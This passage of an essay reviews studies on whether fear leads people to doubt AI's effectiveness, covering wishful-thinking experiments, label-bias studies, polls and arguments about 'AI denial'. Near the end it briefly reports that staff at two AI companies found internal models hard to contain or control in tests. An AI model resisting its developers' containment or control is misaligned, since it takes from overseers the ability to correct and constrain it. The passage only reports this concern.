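The evidence for the other two predictions was weaker. Raising the possible loss from 10 pence to £5 made people more anxious but increased the gap by only 2.7 points, which could be due to chance. Bigger prizes made people concentrate harder and take longer, but they had no detectable effect on wishful thinking with the flashed patterns, even when the larger prize was 200 times the smaller one. In the dot task, people had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. Bigger prizes reduced wishful thinking among those who sometimes counted. The 36 people who always counted were right 88% of the time, and the threat had no significant effect on them.

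Engelmann and colleagues concluded that people don't weigh the consequences of deceiving themselves. They may do it automatically, as far as the evidence allows. Money reduces self-deception only when it leads people to get better evidence.

In the fifth experiment, 600 people had the same chances of finishing with the same sums, but half began with £16 and lost 50 pence at a time, while the others began with nothing and gained 50 pence at a time. Those facing losses were more anxious and leaned about 14 points towards optimism, while those hoping for gains leaned about 5 points towards pessimism. This makes it more likely that anxiety, and not just a preference for more money, caused the optimism. The evidence is still indirect, since losses may differ from gains in other ways.

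### From flashed patterns to technologies

The experiment resembles cases where people fear the harm a technology will do if it works. A translator who would lose her job to a good program is in a similar position to someone who will get a shock if the pattern tilts left, because she fears the answer "it works" as the other person fears the answer "left". So the result gives some direct support to the idea that dread can make people doubt such a technology. If people instead fear the harm a technology will do if it fails, the result predicts that fear will make them more likely to believe it works.

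The translator's doubt may not come from the same process, though. Kunda described people searching for reasons that would satisfy a neutral observer, but the pattern in the experiment stays on the screen for a seventh of a second, which is too short for that search. The translator has months to collect reasons, which could strengthen her doubt or give her time to notice that she is wrong. Her danger is also years away instead of seconds, and Engelmann and colleagues list the length of the wait among the things that future experiments should vary.

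The size of the effect is even harder to apply to technology. It ranged from 4 to 17 points for reasons the researchers couldn't identify, and they warn against using it to predict particular cases. In the shock experiment, participants on average put the chance that they had seen the dangerous pattern at 48.6%, when the true rate was 50%. An opinion poll would probably miss a shift that small. But judging whether a program will replace translators in ten years is much more ambiguous than judging a pattern's tilt, and wishful thinking increased with ambiguity in the experiments.

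Engelmann and colleagues' model also makes it harder to interpret surveys that compare frightened and calm people. If people differ mainly in how anxious they are by nature, the more anxious should show more wishful thinking. But if the main difference is how easily they deceive themselves, those who do it best should feel the least anxious, because self-deception relieves their anxiety. A survey would then find the least fear among the people who most doubt that a machine works, even though fear had caused their doubt. In the experiments, more anxious people showed more wishful thinking, but the link was weak.

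### Threats that seem nearer or stronger

In other experiments, fear has made the threat seem greater. In 2013 the psychologists Shana Cole, Emily Balcetis and David Dunning asked students how far away a live tarantula was, and those who felt more threatened by it thought it was closer. The researchers then randomly assigned people to watch different videos of the same man. Those who saw him talk about guns and his own aggression thought he was standing closer than did those who saw him behave disgustingly or normally.

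Threatening people can also seem bigger. Daniel Fessler and colleagues reported in 2012 that people who saw a photograph of a hand holding a gun guessed that the hand's owner was taller and more muscular than did people who saw the hand holding a tool. Fear may not fully explain this, since viewers could have been thinking of burly gunmen from films.

Judging distance or size, as in these studies, is very different from judging whether a technology works. Judging the threat of a cyberattack is closer, because an attack does harm when it works. Dor, Shandler and colleagues (2024), in *Fear over facts*, surveyed the same people immediately before and after a cyberattack on an Israeli hospital. People who already thought cyberattacks were threatening found them significantly more threatening afterwards, while those who had thought them harmless became more convinced of that.

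Dor and colleagues attribute this to motivated reasoning. Chance variation in people's answers can't easily explain the result, because it tends to bring extreme groups back towards the average. But the researchers couldn't assign people to be alarmed or calm, and the Bayesian objection applies. It could be reasonable for an alarmed person to see the attack as proof that hackers will go after hospitals, and for a calm one to notice that no wider catastrophe had followed. The survey also measured how threatening people found cyberattacks, which isn't quite the same as how well they thought the attackers' methods worked.

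Ryan Shandler, one of the researchers, blames ignorance for much of the alarm. In Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), he says that people picture something far worse than the reality, and that "It's the lack of information that scares them." His example is a supposed attack on a Florida water plant that turned out to be an employee's mistake. He bases this view on his impression from years of research rather than on a test.

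If he is right, vague evidence increases fear of cyberattacks, whereas in Engelmann and colleagues' experiments it made people more hopeful. Both can be true, because ambiguous evidence leaves room for error in either direction. Some people also prefer to expect the worst to avoid disappointment, and a minority of Engelmann and colleagues' participants tended to see the dangerous pattern. Another possibility is that fear makes people exaggerate a threat when they can do something about it. Someone who thinks a tarantula is nearer than it is will step back sooner and lose nothing, but the people waiting for a shock could do nothing to avoid it.

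### Technologies newer than oneself

People can be put off a technology by its age rather than by fear. In Nautilus' *Why Are People Biased Against New Technology?*, the psychologist Matthew Fisher describes an experiment with aerogel, a real but little-known material. Fisher and his colleagues told participants that it dated from either 15 years before or 15 years after their birth. Those who thought aerogel was younger than they were viewed it less favourably and were more sceptical about its effect on society. Further studies with over 60 technologies, including smartphones, found the same tendency.

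Everybody judged the same material, so differences between old and new inventions can't explain the result. If people distrust whatever arrived after they were born, they may call a new machine both dangerous and overrated because it is new. A researcher who compared opinions of old and new technologies could easily mistake the doubt for an effect of fear.

The preference may be partly sensible. For a 40-year-old participant, aerogel was 55 years old in one version of the story and 25 in the other, and people have had 30 more years to find faults in the older technology. Fisher sees a "coherent logic" in letting time show what is worth keeping. Participants rated how good aerogel was for society, so even those who rated it low may not have doubted that it works.

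### Conditions for wishful doubt

If fear causes doubt, it should do so more in some circumstances than in others. Researchers have tested several of these circumstances, but not with people judging whether a technology works.

| Condition | Evidence | Status for wishful thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous evidence | More wishful thinking about harder patterns in all four of Engelmann and colleagues' experiments that tested it | Tested in the laboratory |
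| Size of the threatened loss | No significant difference between losing 10 pence and losing £5 | Tested with small sums |
| Reward for accuracy | Less wishful thinking only among people who could and did gather better evidence | Tested in the laboratory |
| Group identity | Thaler found an effect on trust in sources, but Little and Nunnari found none from party endorsements | Tested in politics, with mixed results |
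| Ability to act on the threat | None from these experiments | Conjecture |
| Regular feedback | None from these experiments | Conjecture |

Jervis had already conjectured, in his work on statesmen, that people are more likely to doubt a threat when they can't act against it. Engelmann and colleagues suggest testing this by letting people pay to prevent an electric shock. For a translator, the equivalent would be an affordable course in another trade. But a translator who can't afford to retrain might become resigned to the translation program's success instead of doubting it, and no experiment has shown which is more likely.

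Feedback should reduce wishful thinking because it makes the evidence less ambiguous. A translator who sees every day how many of a program's sentences needed correcting would find it hard to keep a comforting but mistaken view of it. Engelmann and colleagues didn't tell participants whether each answer was right, and wishful thinking generally persisted into the later rounds. Dietvorst and colleagues did show participants a model's errors, but those participants had no reason to fear the model. A frightened person might also avoid feedback, as some people at risk of a serious illness avoid medical tests. A translator who never opens the program can go on doubting it unless her clients require her to use it.

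## Beliefs about how well AI performs, 2023 to 2026

Two political scientists in Germany, Hemesath and Tepe (2025), tested whether people who disliked AI were worse at noticing when it had done better than a human alternative. In *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, they showed people simple figures for each. Their study is close to the experiment on threatened translators, which nobody has run.

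### Attitudes and arithmetic

In the first of two online studies, 1,692 Germans saw a table of results from a supposed survey about parking permits. Either specialised clerks or a fully automated AI system had processed the applications, and the table showed how many residents were satisfied and dissatisfied with the clerks and with the AI system. Participants then had to say which had done better.

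In one version, 348 people were satisfied with the clerks and 98 were not, while 202 were satisfied with the AI and 41 were not. The clerks had more satisfied customers only because they had more customers. The right answer was the AI, which satisfied 83% of its customers, compared with 78% for the clerks. Other participants saw the same counts with the labels swapped, which made the clerks the right answer.

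Two other groups saw these numbers for "Municipality A" and "Municipality B", with no mention of AI. In those groups, attitudes to AI made no difference to whether people chose the right answer, so opponents of AI weren't just worse at percentages than enthusiasts.

When the table mentioned AI, people's answers depended heavily on their attitudes. Hemesath and Tepe had asked about these beforehand, so they could tell how welcome each result would be. People who got a very unwelcome result were over 20 percentage points less likely to choose the right answer than people who saw the neutral labels, while those who got a very welcome result were about 20 points more likely to choose it.

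The second study, with 2,464 people, used two cases where mistakes could lead to deaths. In one, participants compared self-driving and conventional cars by how many test drives had a dangerous fault. In the other, they compared how well AI and psychiatric experts predicted which prisoners would not commit another serious crime after early release.

| Case | Better result | Worse result | Correct answers overall | Effect of a very unwelcome result | Effect of a very welcome result |
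|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking permits | 202 of 243 people satisfied (83%) | 348 of 446 (78%) | 52% | Over 20 points fewer correct answers | About 20 points more |
| Self-driving cars | 107 of 128 drives without a dangerous fault (84%) | 223 of 298 (75%) | 66% | Similar fall | Similar rise |
| Reoffending | 202 of 243 forecasts correct (83%) | 348 of 446 (78%) | 61% | Similar fall | No significant change |

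These figures include mistakes by both enthusiasts and opponents of AI. The unwelcome result was a win for the AI among people who disliked AI, and a win for the clerks among people who had few complaints about it. Hemesath and Tepe combined both kinds of mistake in their main analysis, so the results don't show which side did worse.

They also don't show that anyone resisted a figure they didn't like. In the parking study only 52% of answers were right, when guessing would give 50%, so many participants probably never worked out the percentages. People who don't work them out have to guess, and will naturally guess what they already expected. If enthusiasts always guessed the AI and sceptics always guessed the clerks, each group would be right only when the table matched what it expected, which is the pattern Hemesath and Tepe found. The results were broadly similar for people who answered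 quickly and slowly. That counts slightly against this explanation, but people who answer slowly can also give up on the calculation and guess.

Hemesath and Tepe measured people's attitudes but didn't try to change them, so something else about the people who disliked AI might explain their answers. Their scale of negative attitudes is a particular problem because it covers both feelings, such as discomfort or finding AI sinister, and concerns that AI makes errors. A person who thinks AI makes a lot of errors already expects it to do worse than a clerk, so the Bayesian objection to studies of congenial evidence applies here too. Hemesath and Tepe partly accept this and suggest repeating the study with tables from an independent scientific body and from a partisan think tank, to see how much people's answers depend on trust in the source.

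They mention no bonus for right answers either, so some participants may have picked the side they supported without believing it.

The self-driving car result does not fit well with the idea that people doubt a technology to comfort themselves. Most people fear that a self-driving car will crash, so anyone looking for comfort would be glad to read that these cars had fewer faults. Yet attitudes had about as much effect as they did with parking permits, where nobody was in danger. Prior expectations or a general dislike of AI would explain this better than fear of a particular harm.

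Opposition to AI in the form of wanting stricter government regulation had less effect than people's attitudes to AI did. It made hardly any difference in the parking study and only a small, doubtful one for cars. For reoffending, people whose views on regulation clashed with the result were up to 15 percentage points less likely to answer correctly. The correlation between wanting stricter regulation and having negative attitudes to AI was only 0.31, so many people must hold one view without the other. But Hemesath and Tepe relied on a single question about regulation because the answers to their set of questions were barely consistent with one another. When they used a different question from the set, the effect was stronger.

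### Threats to competence

An assistant that offers help unasked can make people feel that they aren't up to their job. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, tested whether this also makes them expect less of the assistant. In one experiment, 571 American workers imagined preparing a presentation with an AI add-on for PowerPoint. Some read that they had asked it for help, and others that it had offered help unasked or had gone ahead and drafted the slides. They then rated how much the add-on made them question their competence and how much it would improve their work.

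People who imagined being offered help they hadn't requested felt more threatened than those who imagined asking for it (2.93 against 2.47) and expected the tool to perform slightly worse (5.27 against 5.52). Expected performance was 0.28 points lower for each extra point of threat. At that rate, the extra threat could account for about 0.13 points of the 0.25-point difference in expected performance.

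Meehl suspected this sort of link among clinicians. Here the researchers assigned the event that made people feel threatened, but they didn't assign the threat by itself. Unrequested help may be less useful because the helper doesn't know what the user needs. People who think a tool is poor may also find its offer more insulting, in which case the doubt would come first.

The effect also isn't specific to machines. In Harari and Amir's other experiment, 761 workers imagined getting help from ChatGPT or from a colleague called Taylor. People felt much more threatened when Taylor helped without being asked than when they had requested the help (2.83 against 1.83), and they expected less of it (5.44 against 5.79). The differences were smaller for ChatGPT. Feeling incompetent is also quite different from expecting AI to do serious harm, so the experiments provide little evidence about fear.

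### Labels on stories and articles

Researchers can separate people's opinion of AI from the quality of its work by changing only the author's name. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026), Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans report 16 such experiments on creative writing, with 27,491 participants. People rated a piece lower if they believed an AI model had written or helped write it. The average drop was 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. The researchers tried describing the AI in more human terms and presenting the writing as a collaboration, but nothing reliably removed the penalty.

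The readers seemed to rate the writing lower because they found it less authentic. They could do so without doubting what AI can do. Someone might think a poem about grief was very well written and still care less for it after learning that nobody was grieving.

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found no reliable penalty for the AI label. Their 254 American participants each read one of two short stories by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On a seven-point scale, the stories averaged 4.72 when they carried a human name, 4.52 when they carried Claude's and 4.37 when they carried no name. The differences could easily be due to chance, though the study was too small to rule out a modest penalty like the one Raj and his colleagues found. The label strongly affected how long participants thought the author had spent on the story, about 148 minutes for the human and about six for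 Claude.

Readers with a low opinion of AI were less willing to recommend a story if it carried Claude's name, while the name made little difference to readers with a high opinion of AI. An average across all readers can therefore hide a bias among those who dislike AI. But recommending a story also promotes it, and a reader who objects to AI might not want to do that even if they enjoyed the story.

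A judge can be biased against AI work without fearing AI. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) asked people and 13 AI models to choose between literary passages by a human author and by AI. Some saw the correct labels, some saw AI passages labelled as human, and some saw no labels. Both people and models favoured passages that they were told a human had written, and the models' bias was larger. Language models have no livelihood to protect, but they learned from human writing, so they may have picked up a prejudice that fear helped to create.

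For factual writing, an AI label can affect judgments of accuracy, which are closer to judgments of effectiveness. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports that people thought online content less accurate when it had an AI label, although the label had few wider effects. Readers may be right to trust labeled content less, because chatbots sometimes invent facts. How much less depends on which model wrote the article and when, which a label usually doesn't show.

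For *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), Cun, Ren and colleagues asked 129 students in China to judge the reasoning in two short texts, one by a chatbot from the technology company Baidu and the other by a student. About nine in ten participants could tell which was the chatbot's. The chatbot's text was clearly structured but its evidence was invented, while the student's was vivid but badly argued. Participants who preferred the student's text tended to overlook how well organised the chatbot's was, and those who preferred the chatbot's took its invented studies for real ones.

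In a follow-up with 233 students, Cun and colleagues asked separately about AI's logic and about general attitudes to AI writing. They concluded that students' ratings depended on their existing beliefs about AI's logic, while general attitudes had no significant effect. This would suggest that Hemesath and Tepe's results were also mostly about expectations. However, the reported averages seem to show the opposite pattern, with students who rated AI's text lower having more faith in its logic. This may be a labelling mistake, but until someone checks, the finding is weak evidence.

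### Overestimated time savings

People also overrate AI, often on tasks where they could easily have checked. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, studied 2,691 people and 24 short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. Some participants predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and others did the tasks.

| | Predicted time | Actual time |
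|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| Using a chatbot | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People judged their own speed accurately but expected using the chatbot to take half as long as it did. On the easier tasks, using it took ten seconds longer than working alone. Much of that time went to typing or pasting the question, so the result doesn't show that the model answered badly. The predictions could have been right if people had had a faster way to enter questions.

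Using AI made people's estimates of its speed worse. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to do two tasks with a chatbot and others to do them alone. On later tasks where they had a choice, those who had used the chatbot used AI 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. The chatbot group was also more inclined to believe that AI was quicker. So experience with a technology doesn't always correct people's view of it, perhaps because using it doesn't give them the feedback they need. A person who asks a chatbot to add two numbers, for example, doesn't find out how long the sum would have taken without it.

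These participants may have made an honest mistake rather than indulged in wishful thinking. They could have heard, correctly, that AI saves hours on long reports, and assumed that it must also save seconds on short sums. A sceptic may just as honestly assume that a program which fails at sums must fail at everything. Professionals can make similar mistakes about their own work. Yu and colleagues cite an experiment by Becker and others in which AI slowed software developers down by 19%, contrary to expectations. The developers used tools from early 2025, so the figure can't be applied to the coding agents of late 2026.

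### The moralization of AI

Some people wouldn't want to use AI even if it saved them a lot of time, because they think it is wrong. The psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello has studied them with several colleagues, including Yoel Inbar, who had worked on the surveys of genetically modified food. In the latest version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, they searched 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 for moral language. They found about as much of it in headlines about AI as in those about vaccines and genetically modified organisms. Another version of the paper reports that such language surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E.

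The researchers then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% opposed them, depending on the use. Most opponents said they would still object if AI proved beneficial. They also tended to see a little of it as no more acceptable than a lot, and to think it wrong in every country, not just their own.

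People who objected morally to one use of AI tended to object to the others, so consistently that a single general attitude described their answers best. If people judged each use separately, more of them might reject an AI girlfriend but welcome an AI that checks contracts. However, a general distrust of AI companies could produce the same pattern without any moral conviction.

Opponents with strong moral views usually gave practical reasons for their position, but these reasons are weak evidence of how they arrived at it. Moral coherence would explain the pattern, since someone who feels that AI art is wrong may look for facts to support the feeling and settle on the complaint that the pictures are bad. But a person can also sincerely hold both a moral and a practical objection. People also choose arguments to suit their listeners. An office worker who wants her team to stop using a chatbot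 will probably be more persuasive if she points out its mistakes than if she calls it immoral.

As with genetically modified food, some people may have said that benefits wouldn't change their minds because they couldn't imagine any.

The strongest result comes from behaviour. The researchers invited participants back after 75 or 573 days for a grading task in which using AI would have benefited them. Each increase of one standard deviation in a person's moralization score was associated with 42% less use of AI. Participants who avoided AI gave up that benefit, so their earlier answers can't have been only a way of signalling a stance.

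That still doesn't connect the moral objection to doubt that AI works. The abstract describes all four studies but mentions no measure of how well participants thought AI worked. A person who graded without AI may have thought using it was wrong, or that it would grade badly, or both. The researchers knew that AI would help in this task, but the participants may not have believed it. Asking them to predict the AI's accuracy, with a bonus for a close guess, would have separated moral objection from doubt.

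The conclusions of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* have become more careful. An early abstract, based on two studies, reported support for the idea that moral intuitions guide later reasoning. The latest version concludes only that resistance to AI is partly moral.

Most Americans in these surveys didn't oppose the uses of AI they were asked about. In his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), her supervisor, Michael Inzlicht, describes people who moralize AI as a minority "despite how loud they are." He also says she accepts that refusing to weigh consequences could be a reasonable position on AI.

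### Surveys of worry and trust

In a March 2026 poll of Americans, 80% said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI, and only 21% said they trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time (Quinnipiac University, 2026). These results seem to be good evidence that fear and doubt go together.

The published percentages can't show whether concern about AI is linked to distrust of it, because they don't include how many people were both concerned and distrustful. If 80% are concerned and 79% don't usually trust AI, at least 59% must be both (80 + 79 − 100). But if concern and distrust were unrelated, the overlap would still be about 63% (0.80 × 0.79), so a majority of the country can be both without any link between the two.

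A few days later, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans to choose the words that described their feelings about advances in AI, and 47% chose "concerned" while 38% chose "skeptical". These shares are small enough that all of the sceptical respondents might also have been concerned, or none of them. To show whether the two feelings are linked, pollsters would have to publish how many of the concerned and how many of the unconcerned were sceptical. They would also need to ask what people were sceptical about, since the word could refer to AI's abilities, its makers or its benefits.

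Most Americans expect AI to have large effects on work. In June 2026, 71% told Pew Research Center (2026) that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. The share who felt more concerned than excited about AI hardly changed over the same period, from 51% to 52%. In Quinnipiac University's polls, the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose faster, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026.

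People who expect AI to take jobs presumably think it can do at least some of the work, unless they agree with Doctorow that employers will use it even if it can't. So the polls give little reason to think that the American public as a whole believes AI is useless.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) comes closer to answering the question because it compared people's answers about risk and benefit. It asked 1,100 members of the public and 119 AI experts to judge 71 possible developments in AI. Members of the public who saw more risk tended to see less benefit (a correlation of −0.64), and the link was weaker among experts (−0.30). Earlier research on nuclear power found a similar pattern, and it also measured benefit rather than effectiveness.

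The researchers also asked how likely each development was within ten years, which comes closer to measuring beliefs about what AI will be able to do. On average, the public rated the developments as riskier and less likely than the experts did. Fear might have made the public more doubtful. But the experts also knew more about AI, which gave them good reason to expect progress, and they made their living from it, which gave them a motive to expect it.

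### Claims of "AI denial"

Evidence that many people underrate AI is not enough to support Louis Rosenberg's charge of denial. A person in denial rejects something because it is unwelcome, despite good evidence for it. Someone who tried a free chatbot in 2024, found it poor and never went back may badly underrate the models of December 2026 out of ignorance. Showing that person a current model doing a task they think AI can't do would help distinguish ignorance from denial. If they change their mind, their doubt probably didn't depend on fear.

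Some doubts about AI rest on technical arguments. Cun and colleagues cite several studies that found that language models did well on problems resembling their training data but much worse on unfamiliar ones, or that they abandoned correct answers when someone argued with them. The software engineer François Chollet made a more general argument in 2019. He thought that skill at a familiar task was a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough training data, and that the better measure was how efficiently a system learns something new. Chollet builds AI himself, and nothing in his argument suggests that he wants it to fail.

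He also designed a test to go with it, and the third version, ARC-AGI-3, shows how quickly a good argument can go out of date. It consists of game-like environments whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, the foundation reported that humans could solve every environment and that the leading AI models scored below 1%. That month, a sceptic who said AI couldn't learn simple new games as people do had excellent evidence, however they felt about AI.

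By November 2026, sceptics could no longer say that AI was unable to learn the games in ARC Prize's test. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) reports ARC Prize's results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% in a setup adapted for the company's models and 70.3% in the standard one. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, from the same month, gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the standard setup. Sceptics could still say that the perfect score had needed a special setup.

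Anyone accusing a sceptic of denial therefore needs to check when the claim was made. Relying on the March result would be a sign of denial in December, if the sceptic had seen the November results, but not in April.

A sceptic who accepts the new result and moves on to another test is harder to judge. Meehl saw clinicians make a series of retreats like this and took it as a sign of resistance. But no test covers everything that people mean by intelligence, and ARC Prize looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. It also verified OpenAI's perfect score. A sceptic who says in advance what result would change their mind, and changes it when that result comes, isn't behaving like someone in denial.

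Believers in AI have also made predictions with deadlines. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals are still training them. Hinton may have been right about some kinds of scan, but he underestimated how much else the job involves. Critics thought Frey and Osborne had made the same mistake about other occupations.

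Hinton's fear of AI grew with his belief in its abilities. When he left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, he said he no longer thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years or more away. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, expects such a system to be capable of killing everyone. Both men fear the harm AI could do by working well, and neither eases that fear by doubting that it will.

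There is some experimental evidence that people's beliefs about an AI's powers can affect how dangerous it seems. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), researchers varied the description of an AI system, and people saw it as more harmful when it was described as more autonomous. Their views on policy seemed to change little. Autonomy isn't the same as effectiveness, though, since a system can act on its own and still perform poorly.

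Some of the people most worried about AI have the most direct knowledge of the strongest models. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their best internal models could be released safely. According to Axios, both companies had models far more powerful than the public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal didn't make it safe.

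These employees have a lot to fear and work with the models every day, so they should be tempted to think AI is weak if fear generally has that effect. They also have the clearest evidence of how well the models work, which according to Kunda leaves little room for a comforting belief. Critics who regard warnings from AI companies as marketing could answer that the staff benefit if their models seem powerful. That might be a reason to suspect them of overrating AI, whereas the denial that Rosenberg describes would lead them to underrate it.
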